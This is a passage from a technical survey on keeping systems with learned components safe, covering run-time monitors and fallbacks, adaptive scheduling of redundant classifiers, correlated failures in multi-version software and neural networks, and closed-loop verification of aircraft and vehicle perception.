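A classifier can also act as its own monitor. If its highest score is below a threshold, it returns "I don't know", and the system passes the picture to a slower classifier. The last classifier in the chain must always give an answer the designer can rely on. Researchers in real-time systems call the earlier classifiers IDK classifiers, and Baruah and Burns use them in the fault-tolerant system that compares several classifiers' answers.

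The scheduling problem is to choose which classifiers to run, and in what order, so that the average time is short and the dependable one can still finish before the deadline. Suppose A takes 4 milliseconds and answers 60 percent of the time, B takes 10 and answers 80 percent of the time, and the dependable classifier D takes 50. If A and B give up independently of each other, the options are:

| Chain | Average time | Longest time |
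|---|---|---|
| D alone | 50 ms | 50 ms |
| A, D | 24 ms | 54 ms |
| B, D | 20 ms | 60 ms |
| A, B, D | 12 ms | 64 ms |
| B, A, D | 14.8 ms | 64 ms |

With no deadline, running the classifiers in increasing order of C/P gives the lowest average time, where C is a classifier's running time and P is its probability of giving an answer. For two neighbouring classifiers A and B, running A first takes C_A + (1 − P_A)C_B on average, and running B first takes C_B + (1 − P_B)C_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when C_A/P_A is less than C_B/P_B. Here the ratios are 6.7 for A and 12.5 for B, so A goes first. Including a classifier whose ratio is higher than D's running time increases the average time.

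A deadline complicates the choice. If it is 62 milliseconds, there is no time for both A and B, and B alone is better than A alone although its ratio is worse. The designer can solve such cases by dynamic programming. List the classifiers in order of their ratios, and let E(i, s) be the shortest average time from classifier i onwards when s milliseconds remain beyond what D needs. Then

E(i, s) = the smaller of E(i+1, s) and Cᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) × E(i+1, s − Cᵢ)

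where the second option is available only if Cᵢ is at most s, and E equals D's running time after the last IDK classifier.

Errors in the probabilities only make the chain slower. For example, if B can answer everything that A can, it is less useful once A has given up, and the chain A, B, D takes 18 milliseconds on average instead of 12. The longest time is still 64 milliseconds.

The fallback can't correct A's wrong answers, because the chain stops at the first answer it gets. If A answers 60 percent of the time and one in every 1,000 of its answers is wrong, the chain is wrong at least 6 times in 10,000 (3.2 points), however dependable D is. Adjusting the threshold at which A gives up can reduce these mistakes, but engineers still have to establish how often A is confidently wrong, which the chain was supposed to make unnecessary. For perception, there may also be no dependable D.

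### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Perception is easier to monitor where other sensors can measure the same quantity. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace under DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. A neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly. The safety requirement is to stay on the runway or taxiway, with as few unnecessary stops as possible.

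Three monitors estimate the same distance without a neural network:

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation | Adds up measured velocity | By default |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the centre line by its edges and pattern | If satellite navigation is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial sensors | Add up measured acceleration | If both others are unavailable |

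The inertial monitor comes last because its errors accumulate quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared shifts the estimated position by half a metre after ten seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. The system therefore starts the inertial monitor from the best estimate from the other two monitors. It also uses the vision monitor to correct the satellite-based position.

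A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. It only helps decide when the aircraft may resume normal taxiing after an intervention. This limited role seems wise because no one can guarantee much about such detectors.

The system can order the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, depending on where it is and where it would come to rest. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues these orders, with proofs that it is correct.

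To test the design, the researchers deliberately trained networks badly. One had seen only morning pictures and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These few runs with planted defects confirm that the mechanism works but don't give a failure rate for it. The method also relies on the runway having a fixed position on a map, so that satellite navigation can locate the aircraft relative to it. The same check isn't available for pedestrians, because no map shows where they are.

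*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, NASA Ames) later added a second network to a similar taxiing system. The paper first used many simulated journeys of about three minutes each to find where each network performs well. One network had a small bias on one side of the centre line, while the other did better there but made large errors far out on the opposite side. If the active network stops meeting its requirements, the monitor tries the other before resorting to the fallback.

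This should reduce how often the system needs the fallback. He and Schumann treat the monitor's approval as assurance that the newly chosen network will perform safely, but that approval is based on a statistical model of simulator runs. The approval therefore has the same weaknesses as other test evidence, and the worst-case guarantee still comes from the fallback.

### Needless interventions

Raising the threshold b makes a monitor reject more good outputs along with the bad ones. Even if it rejects only one good output in 1,000, a monitor that makes 36,000 checks an hour in a vehicle will intervene 36 times an hour without cause. If each intervention is an emergency stop, the vehicle is unusable and endangers the traffic behind it.

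The developers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The system must not take over during a landing or while refuelling in the air. A 1995 study had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when they would consider an intervention justified. The developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible. One pilot predicted that a single false alarm would lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove any guarantee it provides.

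Hobbs and colleagues also mention that pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98 percent reliable. If that means it prevents 98 of every 100 crashes that would otherwise happen, it adds 1.7 points on the vehicle's scale. This is very valuable as a backup for a trained pilot, but far too little as the main protection against a network that often makes dangerous mistakes.

Monitors can also switch back and forth between the learned controller and the fallback. In the braking example, the car keeps its 2-metre margin while it brakes. Once its speed falls to 20 metres per second, holding that speed for a tenth of a second uses up exactly 2 metres, so the monitor returns control to the learned controller, then takes it back a moment later. This switching, called chatter, is unpleasant for passengers and wears out the brakes. A designer can prevent it by keeping the fallback in control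 until the car has stopped or the obstacle has gone. Another method, active set invariance filtering, changes each command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, which gives smoother control but requires more computation.

### The cost of the trusted parts

Run-time assurance lets a system use a component that nobody can verify, but it adds several others that must be verified. Hobbs and colleagues warn that these additional parts can fail, require their own certification evidence and give attackers more targets. They advise against the method where a simple controller alone would meet the requirements. Cofer questions whether engineers can always design monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component.

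Verifying the code, at least, has become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to be rare because it was slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. The new proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs, but people do have to understand the statements being proved.

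Those statements are about software. One might, for example, rule out memory errors for every input up to a certain size. A monitor with such a proof will not crash, but it can still approve a fatal command if it uses the dry-road braking distance on a wet road. Engineers have to establish separately that the monitor's rule is right for the physical system.

The fallback limits min(b, f), so easier verification can still raise the guarantee by making it practical to verify a better fallback. Sha notes that replacing Bubble Sort with a faster verified program would improve the sorting system's worst case. Similarly, a vehicle whose only verified fallback is to brake in its lane might get one that steers onto the hard shoulder. But that manoeuvre is safe only if the shoulder is empty, which the vehicle would need its cameras to check.

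## Can several unreliable components together reach a guaranteed level?

With a fallback, a system can guarantee only what one trusted component can provide, and for a task such as spotting pedestrians, there may be no such component. A designer can instead combine several components that are each too unreliable alone. The vehicle that checks its path works this way. In a 2022 paper, Baruah and colleagues show how to schedule its components so that their combined uncertainty always reaches a target before a deadline.

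### Running components until the uncertainty is low enough

Each component has a worst-case and a typical upper limit on its uncertainty, the probability that its "clear" is wrong. The three components from the points scale look like this when written as probabilities:

| Component | Running time | Worst-case uncertainty | Typical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ |
| B | 3 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
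| C | 4 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

The target for the combined uncertainty is 10⁻⁹, and the deadline is 8 time units. The vehicle calculates the combined uncertainty by multiplying the uncertainties of the components it has run. Running all three would take 9 units and miss the deadline.

A designer who fixes the order in advance has to choose B and C, which together guarantee 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹ after 7 units. The vehicle then needs both even in typical conditions.

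An adaptive plan starts with C. If C returns 10⁻⁶ or better, the vehicle needs only another factor of 10⁻³, which A guarantees, so it finishes after 6 units. If C returns something worse, the vehicle runs B and finishes after 7 units. A deadline of 9 units would leave time to run all three components if A or B did badly, so the vehicle could start with A and typically finish after 5.

The saving can be much larger. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁶ and the deadline is 100. One slow component takes 99 units and guarantees 10⁻⁴. Two quick components each take 1 unit and guarantee only 10⁻², but typically reach 10⁻⁴. A fixed plan has to include the slow component and takes 100 units. An adaptive plan runs a quick component first and typically finishes after 2 units.

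### Finding the safe choices

As in the model with additive values, a component is safe to run if the target stays within reach even at its worst-case bound, but time can now run out. Let M(S, d) be the lowest uncertainty that the components in set S can guarantee within time d. If the system still needs uncertainty q, component i is safe when

qᵢ × M(S without i, d − dᵢ) ≤ q

where qᵢ is its worst-case uncertainty and dᵢ its running time. At the start of the example, the check gives:

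| First component | Time left | Best guarantee from the others | Combined | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁸ | No |
| B | 5 | 10⁻⁵ (C) | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |
| C | 4 | 10⁻⁴ (B) | 10⁻⁹ | Yes |

The designer picks the safe choice with the shortest typical time. Starting with B typically takes 7 units, so C is better. Baruah and colleagues prepare one main sequence for typical conditions and a backup sequence for each step. If a component does worse than its typical limit, the vehicle switches to the backup and stays with it. This lets the vehicle make decisions almost instantly while driving.

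The preparation is harder. Even deciding whether any safe choice exists is NP-hard, because it includes a version of the knapsack problem in which the items' values multiply instead of adding. The stages in the 2020 model ran in a fixed order, but here the components can run in any order, each at most once. The table for M therefore needs a row for every subset of components. Three components have seven non-empty subsets, and 20 have about a million.

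In their experiments, Baruah and colleagues generated 250 random sets of components for each size from 3 to 20. Preparing the sequences took about 15 minutes for 20 components and less than a second for ten or fewer, which is as many as they expect a vehicle to use. For most sizes, the adaptive plan typically took less than half as long as the best fixed plan. It remained at least as fast provided that components fell back to their worst-case uncertainty in fewer than 45 percent of runs.

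These savings are for hypothetical components. Baruah and colleagues drew the components' parameters from uniform distributions because they found no convincing evidence in the machine-learning literature for any other choice.

### One shared cause

Multiplying 10⁻⁵ by 10⁻⁴ is correct only if B is wrong no more often when C is wrong than when C is right. Baruah and colleagues state this independence assumption but do not test it.

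Suppose that 1 percent of C's failures have a cause, such as low sun on a wet road, that also makes B fail. The probability that both are wrong is then at least 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the product of their failure probabilities. The pair earns seven points instead of nine, but the vehicle would still finish on time and register its target as met. A longer deadline would not help if the same cause also makes A fail. The product for all three components is 10⁻¹², but the probability that all three are wrong would still be at least 10⁻⁷.

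Testing cannot easily rule out shared failures. For the product to hold, at most one in 10,000 of C's failures may coincide with a failure of B. By the 3/n rule, testers would need to see about 30,000 failures of C with none shared by B. C fails at most once in 100,000 answers, so this takes at least 3 billion answers, as many as testing the pair directly would take. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very low failure rates.

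Running components in sequence can make their errors dependent. Baruah and colleagues mention as an advantage that a camera component and a lidar component can each benefit from the other's earlier result. But a component that uses another's output may also repeat its mistakes.

### Programs written separately

Engineers first met this problem in conventional software. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

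Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that, if failures were independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, but this happened 1,255 times. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall.

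About half of the faults involved at least two programs. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry rather than the specification. They caution that they studied only one problem, and that their result does not mean multi-version programming never works. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

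In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, while 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake of confusing the circle through three points with the smallest circle that contains them.

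Voting still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the maximum fell from 10,469 to 419. Some 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, almost the maximum. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the failures caused by isolated mistakes but hardly any of those caused by the shared mistake.

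### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programmers who work independently do not produce programs that fail independently. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two randomly chosen programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

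P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the product that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to learned components. Suppose 1 percent of a vehicle's checks take place in fog, and two components are each wrong in 10 percent of foggy checks and never wrong otherwise. Each is then wrong once in 1,000 checks overall. If their mistakes in fog are independent of each other, both are wrong in 1 percent of foggy checks, which is once in 10,000 checks overall. Multiplying their overall error rates would wrongly give once in a million.

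In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs and the system follows the majority. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to keep the failure rate below one in a billion. With a distribution of input difficulty that they consider reasonable, the system needs 17. On inputs where more than half of all programs would fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The vehicle avoids this particular problem because it stops whenever one component reports a hazard, so a false "clear" occurs only if every component it has run is wrong.

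Debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off. Developers who retrain all their networks on the same difficult pictures could face it too.

### Networks trained separately

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured the correlation between the two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from separate data. Changing the network's design or its starting values had little effect on the correlation.

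For two components that each fail with a small probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

Even a slight correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of a second component. If each fails once in 10,000 times, the result is:

| Correlation ρ | Probability that both fail | Points the second component adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 4 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
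| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 0.2 |

The measured correlations come from weak networks that were wrong on 9 to 34 percent of the pictures, so they may not apply to components that fail once in 10,000 times. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the pictures into eight groups by how confident the two networks were, and the correlation in the most confident group was 0.99 or higher. This suggests that better components will not necessarily be more independent. Some of the shared errors in that group may be wrong labels in the test data, but a vehicle relies on such confident answers.

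Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different mistakes. This could bring the average correlation down to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

Larger detectors show a similar pattern. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested combinations of detectors on 2,000 scenes from a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false detections as errors:

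| Combination | Share of objects that every version gets wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from the same family | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n and FCOS, a different design | 7.8% |
| Five detectors of different designs | 4.4% |
| YOLOv8n with five camera positions | 9.7% |

Adding a detector with a different design helps more than adding a similar one. But if the errors were independent, the figures for the two pairs would be roughly 4 and 3 percent. Going from one detector to five adds only 0.6 points on the vehicle's scale, even if the system always picks the right answer when the detectors disagree.

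Researchers have found shared errors in language models too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing models from different families barely reduced the errors they shared.

### Different sensors

If two networks process the same image, fog in it affects both. A component that uses another kind of sensor may have trouble with different inputs. For example, low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. With different sensors, the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula becomes a covariance, which can be zero or negative.

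Experiments support the use of different sensors. *VaLID* (2024) reports that camera-based detectors find some objects that a lidar-based detector misses. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a clean camera combined with a 90 percent blocked lidar consistently did better than the blocked lidar alone. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing networks the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more efficiently than their other methods, but the remaining correlation was still far too high to allow the reduction in testing that would be possible with independent networks.

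According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated conditions such as glare, but can be wrong for software and calibration faults. A software fault may freeze or delay the data before the system combines it. A calibration fault may shift where one sensor places objects relative to another, while every sensor appears to work normally.

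*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that merging camera, radar and lidar data into a single channel leaves the sensors with no independence, even where their fields of view overlap. It considers a second channel that could drive safely with radar and lidar alone. Engineers would then need to know how often both channels miss the same object. They cannot learn this by comparing the channels' outputs during ordinary driving, because the outputs agree when both channels miss the same cyclist.

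### When the reported uncertainty is wrong

The vehicle multiplies the uncertainties its components report, so those reports also have to be accurate. A component is calibrated if its answers are wrong as often as it reports. For example, of the answers it gives with an uncertainty of 1 in 1,000, about 1 in 1,000 should be wrong.

A network's raw scores do not guarantee this. When there are two possible answers, a network commonly turns the difference s between their scores into an uncertainty of 1/(1 + eˢ), so a difference of 11.5 gives about 1 in 100,000. Even after the network classifies every training picture correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by increasing this difference, so networks often become overconfident.

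Engineers can correct this by dividing all scores by a constant, chosen so that the reported uncertainties match the error rates on separate test pictures. If the constant is 2, the answer above has an uncertainty of about 1 in 300. Confirming a reported uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 answers with that uncertainty, all correct.

Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Suppose both components in the earlier fog example output an uncertainty of 1 in 1,000 for every picture. Both are calibrated, because each is wrong once in 1,000 checks. If the vehicle moves to a coast where one check in five is in fog (a distribution shift), each component is wrong once in 50 checks but still outputs 1 in 1,000. The vehicle calculates a combined uncertainty of one in a million, but both components are wrong on the same check once in 500 checks.

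A better component would report an uncertainty of 1 in 10 whenever there is fog. Its worst-case uncertainty in the 2022 model would then be 1 in 10, unless the operating domain excludes fog. A component that always reports 1 in 100,000 would have a much lower worst-case bound, however often it is wrong. Baruah and colleagues treat components as black boxes and rely on the reported uncertainties, so their method cannot distinguish a good component from an overconfident one. The designer has to establish that the real error rate is within the bound.

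### Allowing for dependence

Engineers can multiply error bounds that hold in every situation, as long as nothing else connects the components' mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows that they cannot simply multiply average error rates. If B's error rate is at most 10⁻⁴ and C's is at most 10⁻⁵ in every situation, including the thickest permitted fog, then both are wrong at the same time at most 10⁻⁹ of the time in every situation. In the fog example, the worst-case error rates are 1 in 10, and their product of 1 in 100 is the correct joint rate in fog.

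When Gottschalk and colleagues grouped pictures by the networks' confidence, they still found a correlation of at least 0.23 between the networks' mistakes in every group. Something else may well connect the mistakes, such as a pedestrian's dark clothing.

Another approach is to assume some dependence and put a limit on it. Reliability engineers often use a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with its partner. If β is the share of C's failures that also defeat B, and B's other failures are independent of C's, then

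P(both fail) ≤ β × P(C fails) + P(B fails) × P(C fails)

With β at 1 percent, C can fail at most about once in 10 million times if the pair is to reach 10⁻⁹. That is about 100 times stricter than the original requirement of 10⁻⁵, but showing that C meets it takes only about 30 million correct test answers, compared with 3 billion for testing the pair directly.

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the same kind of saving for a self-driving car's perception. By their most favourable estimate, direct testing requires 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to 52 million, but if the subsystems have a correlation of 0.01, the total is 37 billion.

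The limit of 1 percent needs its own justification. To show this by testing, testers would have to see about 300 failures of C, none of them shared with B. If C fails once in 10 million times, this again takes 3 billion answers, so the evidence has to come mainly from the design. Knight and Leveson note that hardware engineers look for common causes of failure in redundant parts and change the design to remove them or make them less likely, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. For the vehicle, this could mean separate power supplies and calibration checks for the camera and the radar, and networks that share no training data.

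## Is a bound on each component the right target, or should the whole system be bounded?

The safety arguments so far have mostly combined separate figures for each component, such as worst-case value bounds or uncertainties, into a total. Agrawal and colleagues saw no alternative. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, published in 2026, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues argue that designers of complex systems can no longer assume ideal components. They propose calculating how far all the imperfect components together can push the system off its intended path. For example, the requirement "this task never misses its deadline" might become "the car never strays more than half a metre from its ideal line".

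### How errors build up in a control loop

Suppose a camera measures how far a car is from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller removes half of the measured offset. If x is the true offset and e is the measurement error, the next offset is

x − ½(x + e) = ½x − ½e

A single measurement that is wrong by 2 metres moves a centred car 1 metre sideways. If the next measurements are right, the offset shrinks to 0.5 metres and then 0.25. If the same error persists, the offset grows to 1.5 metres, then 1.75, and approaches 2. A car with 1.2 metres to spare on each side therefore survives an isolated error but not two in a row. The additive model from 2020 does not include this recovery after correct measurements.

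Xu and colleagues measure such effects in two ways. The first is deviation, the greatest distance between the system's actual path and its nominal path, which is the path it would follow with perfect components:

Dev = the maximum, over all steps up to a chosen horizon, of the distance between the two paths

The system is safe if every path that the imperfections allow stays within a fixed margin of the nominal path. Control engineers have traditionally focused on stability, meaning that a system returns to its intended state after a disturbance. The car in the example is stable, but it can leave its lane on the way back to the centre.

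The second measure is calculated for all possible paths together rather than one at a time. If the measurement error is always between −ε and ε, and the offset is between −r and r, the next offset is between −(r + ε)/2 and (r + ε)/2. Starting from zero, the limit on the offset grows to ε/2, then 3ε/4, then 7ε/8, and never exceeds ε. If every measurement is within 0.2 metres of the truth, a car that starts at the centre stays within 0.2 metres of it. These ranges are called reachable sets, and their greatest width shows how uncertain the car's position can become. For systems with several state variables, the same calculation uses matrices and many-sided shapes, which are enlarged slightly where necessary so that the bound still holds.

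### At least m good results in any k

A learned component may be unable to keep every measurement within 0.2 metres. A looser requirement, called a weakly hard constraint, demands at least m good results in any k consecutive ones. Suppose that a bad measurement is wrong by at most 2 metres and a good one is exact. If at least one of any two measurements is good, bad ones can come every second step. The highest offset p then approaches the value that repeats after two steps:

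p = p/4 + 1, so p ≈ 1.33 metres

If at least two of any three are good, bad ones can come only every third step:

p = p/8 + 1, so p ≈ 1.14 metres

The car has 1.2 metres to spare, so only the second constraint keeps it in its lane. An average error rate cannot replace either constraint, because even if only one measurement in 100 is bad, the car can leave its lane when two bad ones occur together.

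Xu and colleagues apply these constraints to missed deadlines, after which the controller might repeat its last command or send none. For a model of a small racing car with a safety margin of 0.56, a statistical method gave an estimated maximum deviation of 0.364 if the controller meets at least one deadline in any three. The estimate rose to 0.557 for one in four and 0.75 for one in five, so the car barely stays within the margin when the controller misses three deadlines out of four. Such estimates need checking, because for an electric motor with a margin of 0.1, the researchers list an estimated deviation of 0.055 but an actual one of 0.157. Unless that is a misprint, the schedule was unsafe.

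### Which estimate needs to be accurate?

The same researchers tested learned components in a racing simulator. Three networks used lidar data to estimate the width of the track, the car's distance from the right-hand wall and its heading, and a controller steered towards the middle. Larger networks were more accurate. For each combination of sizes, the researchers simulated 12 seconds of driving from 21 starting positions. These are some of the results:

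| Width network | Distance network | Heading network | Total size | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 kB | 192 kB | 24 kB | 408 kB | 0.052 |
| 24 kB | 192 kB | 192 kB | 408 kB | 0.069 |
| 192 kB | 24 kB | 24 kB | 240 kB | 0.063 |
| 66 kB | 24 kB | 24 kB | 114 kB | 0.053 |
| 24 kB | 24 kB | 66 kB | 114 kB | 0.149 |

A 114 kB set of networks kept the car closer to its ideal path than one of the 408 kB sets did, because it used its extra memory for the width network. Before the tests, the researchers calculated how strongly errors in each estimate would disturb the car. They correctly expected heading to matter least, but their calculation gave width and distance equal importance. In the smallest sets, a better width network helped far more than a better distance network.

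In one case, the system performed worse with a more accurate component. Replacing the 66 kB width network with the 192 kB one cut the mean squared error of the width estimate from 0.227 to 0.025, but the system's average deviation rose from 0.053 to 0.063. The rise could be due to chance, since there were only 21 runs per set, or the smaller network's errors may have partly cancelled those of the distance network.

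### Verified advice that leads to a near-collision

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise drones on avoiding other aircraft, show that a system can be unsafe even when its components have good results. Each property that verification tools have proved for these networks concerns the output of a single run, not what happens as the aircraft turns and the networks give new advice every second.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters using closed-loop verification, which covers the controller and the physical system together over time. They started from every possible near-collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time to find which earlier positions and advice could have led there. To make the number of cases finite, they rounded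 each position, speed and heading to a grid before running the networks. If they could trace a near-collision back to a point where the aircraft were still out of the system's range, about 60,800 feet apart, they replayed that encounter without the rounding.

Their assumptions favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the drone followed advice immediately and exactly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They still found near-collisions, usually within a minute of computing. In one encounter, a faster aircraft approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of its way, and the networks turned the drone back into the other aircraft's path.

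Random simulation rarely finds such cases. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters included 17 near-collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging.

The same method can also prove safety. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that no encounter ends in a near-collision, provided the system rounds its inputs as their analysis does. These speeds are around the speed of sound and faster than airliners fly, so the proof is of little use for most drones. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision in the original system.

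### A taxiing system with an inaccurate network

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) sorted these estimates into five zones for position and three for heading. On 11,108 test images, the network chose the right position zone 62 percent of the time and the right heading zone 70 percent of the time.

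Many of these errors do little harm because the controller can correct them at the next step. The network confused the two sides of the centre line in only 8 of about 7,000 off-centre pictures. Its heading errors were more serious, since it mistook a heading to the right for one to the left 10.7 percent of the time.

To find out how often such errors would endanger the aircraft, the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table of error frequencies. For example, when the aircraft is heading straight, the table gives a 67.5 percent chance that the estimate is "straight", a 30.4 percent chance that it is "left" and a 2.1 percent chance that it is "right". A program called a probabilistic model checker combines the table with simple models of the controller and the aircraft. It calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line, which takes it off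 the taxiway, or turns more than 35 degrees from the line's direction.

For an aircraft that starts on the line and heading straight, the published probabilities imply a 0.9 percent chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves and a 1.7 percent chance of turning too far. The researchers also tried a run-time check that rejects about 18 percent of pictures and takes new ones. This raised the network's accuracy only from 62 to 66 percent for position and from 70 to 76 percent for heading. But the two risks fall to about 0.4 and 0.8 percent by the same calculation, ignoring cases where the system gives up. They fall mainly because the check cuts the share of rightward headings mistaken for leftward ones from 10.7 to 4.8 percent.

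These risks are rough estimates. In the model, any right turn while the aircraft is heading right counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The model also treats errors at successive steps as independent, although glare that causes one error will probably cause another a moment later. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test pictures represent future use, with no distribution shift. They calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of pictures, but only for very short journeys, because longer ones exceeded a two-hour computing limit.

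### Working backwards to a detection distance

In the TaxiNet model, no single misreading causes a failure while the aircraft is on the centre line and heading straight. When the aircraft is at the left edge and heading left, anything other than a right turn causes a failure. The network therefore needs to be much more accurate in some situations than in others.

Engineers can write such requirements as contracts, which state what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold. For a perception contract, they start from the system's safety requirement and work back to the errors the controller can tolerate in each region. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this kind of reasoning to TaxiNet, using a simplified model of the controller and the aircraft.

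A braking car shows how the derivation works. Suppose it travels at 30 metres per second and must stop at least 2 metres short of any stationary obstacle. The contracts might be:

| Part | Guarantee | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Slow the car by at least 6 metres per second squared | 75 m |
| Controller | Full braking within 0.5 seconds of a report | 15 m |
| Perception | A report in at least one of any five consecutive pictures, taken ten times a second | 15 m |
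| Safety margin | | 2 m |
| **Total** | | **107 m** |

The perception component must therefore meet its guarantee for every obstacle up to 107 metres away. For a speed v and a braking rate a, the distance is

D = 2 + v²/2a + v × (0.5 + 0.5)

This contract is surprisingly lenient in one respect, because the detector can miss the obstacle in 80 percent of pictures. But a detector that finds the obstacle in 99.9 percent of pictures breaks the contract if it ever misses five in a row. The required distance also depends on the speed and the road:

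| Speed | Dry road (6 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 20 m | 29 m |
| 20 m/s | 55 m | 89 m |
| 30 m/s | 107 m | 182 m |

Engineers can also use the formula in reverse. If they can guarantee detection only up to 90 metres, the car may travel at 27 metres per second on a dry road and at 20 on a wet one.

### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Engineers will usually have different kinds of evidence for different contracts. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines machine-checked proofs, simulated tests and stated assumptions, such as a sensor manufacturer's specification. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least

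p₁ + p₂ − 1

This is true even if the two contracts tend to fail together. The tool also records which evidence supports each part of the result, and produces an assurance case.

They demonstrate it on a simulated emergency braking system that measures the distance to the car ahead with a radar, a laser and a learned camera component, and uses the middle of the three readings. They assume that the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's if there is no rain or snow. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one is too, however wrong the camera is. In these conditions, the safety argument needs no bound on the learned component.

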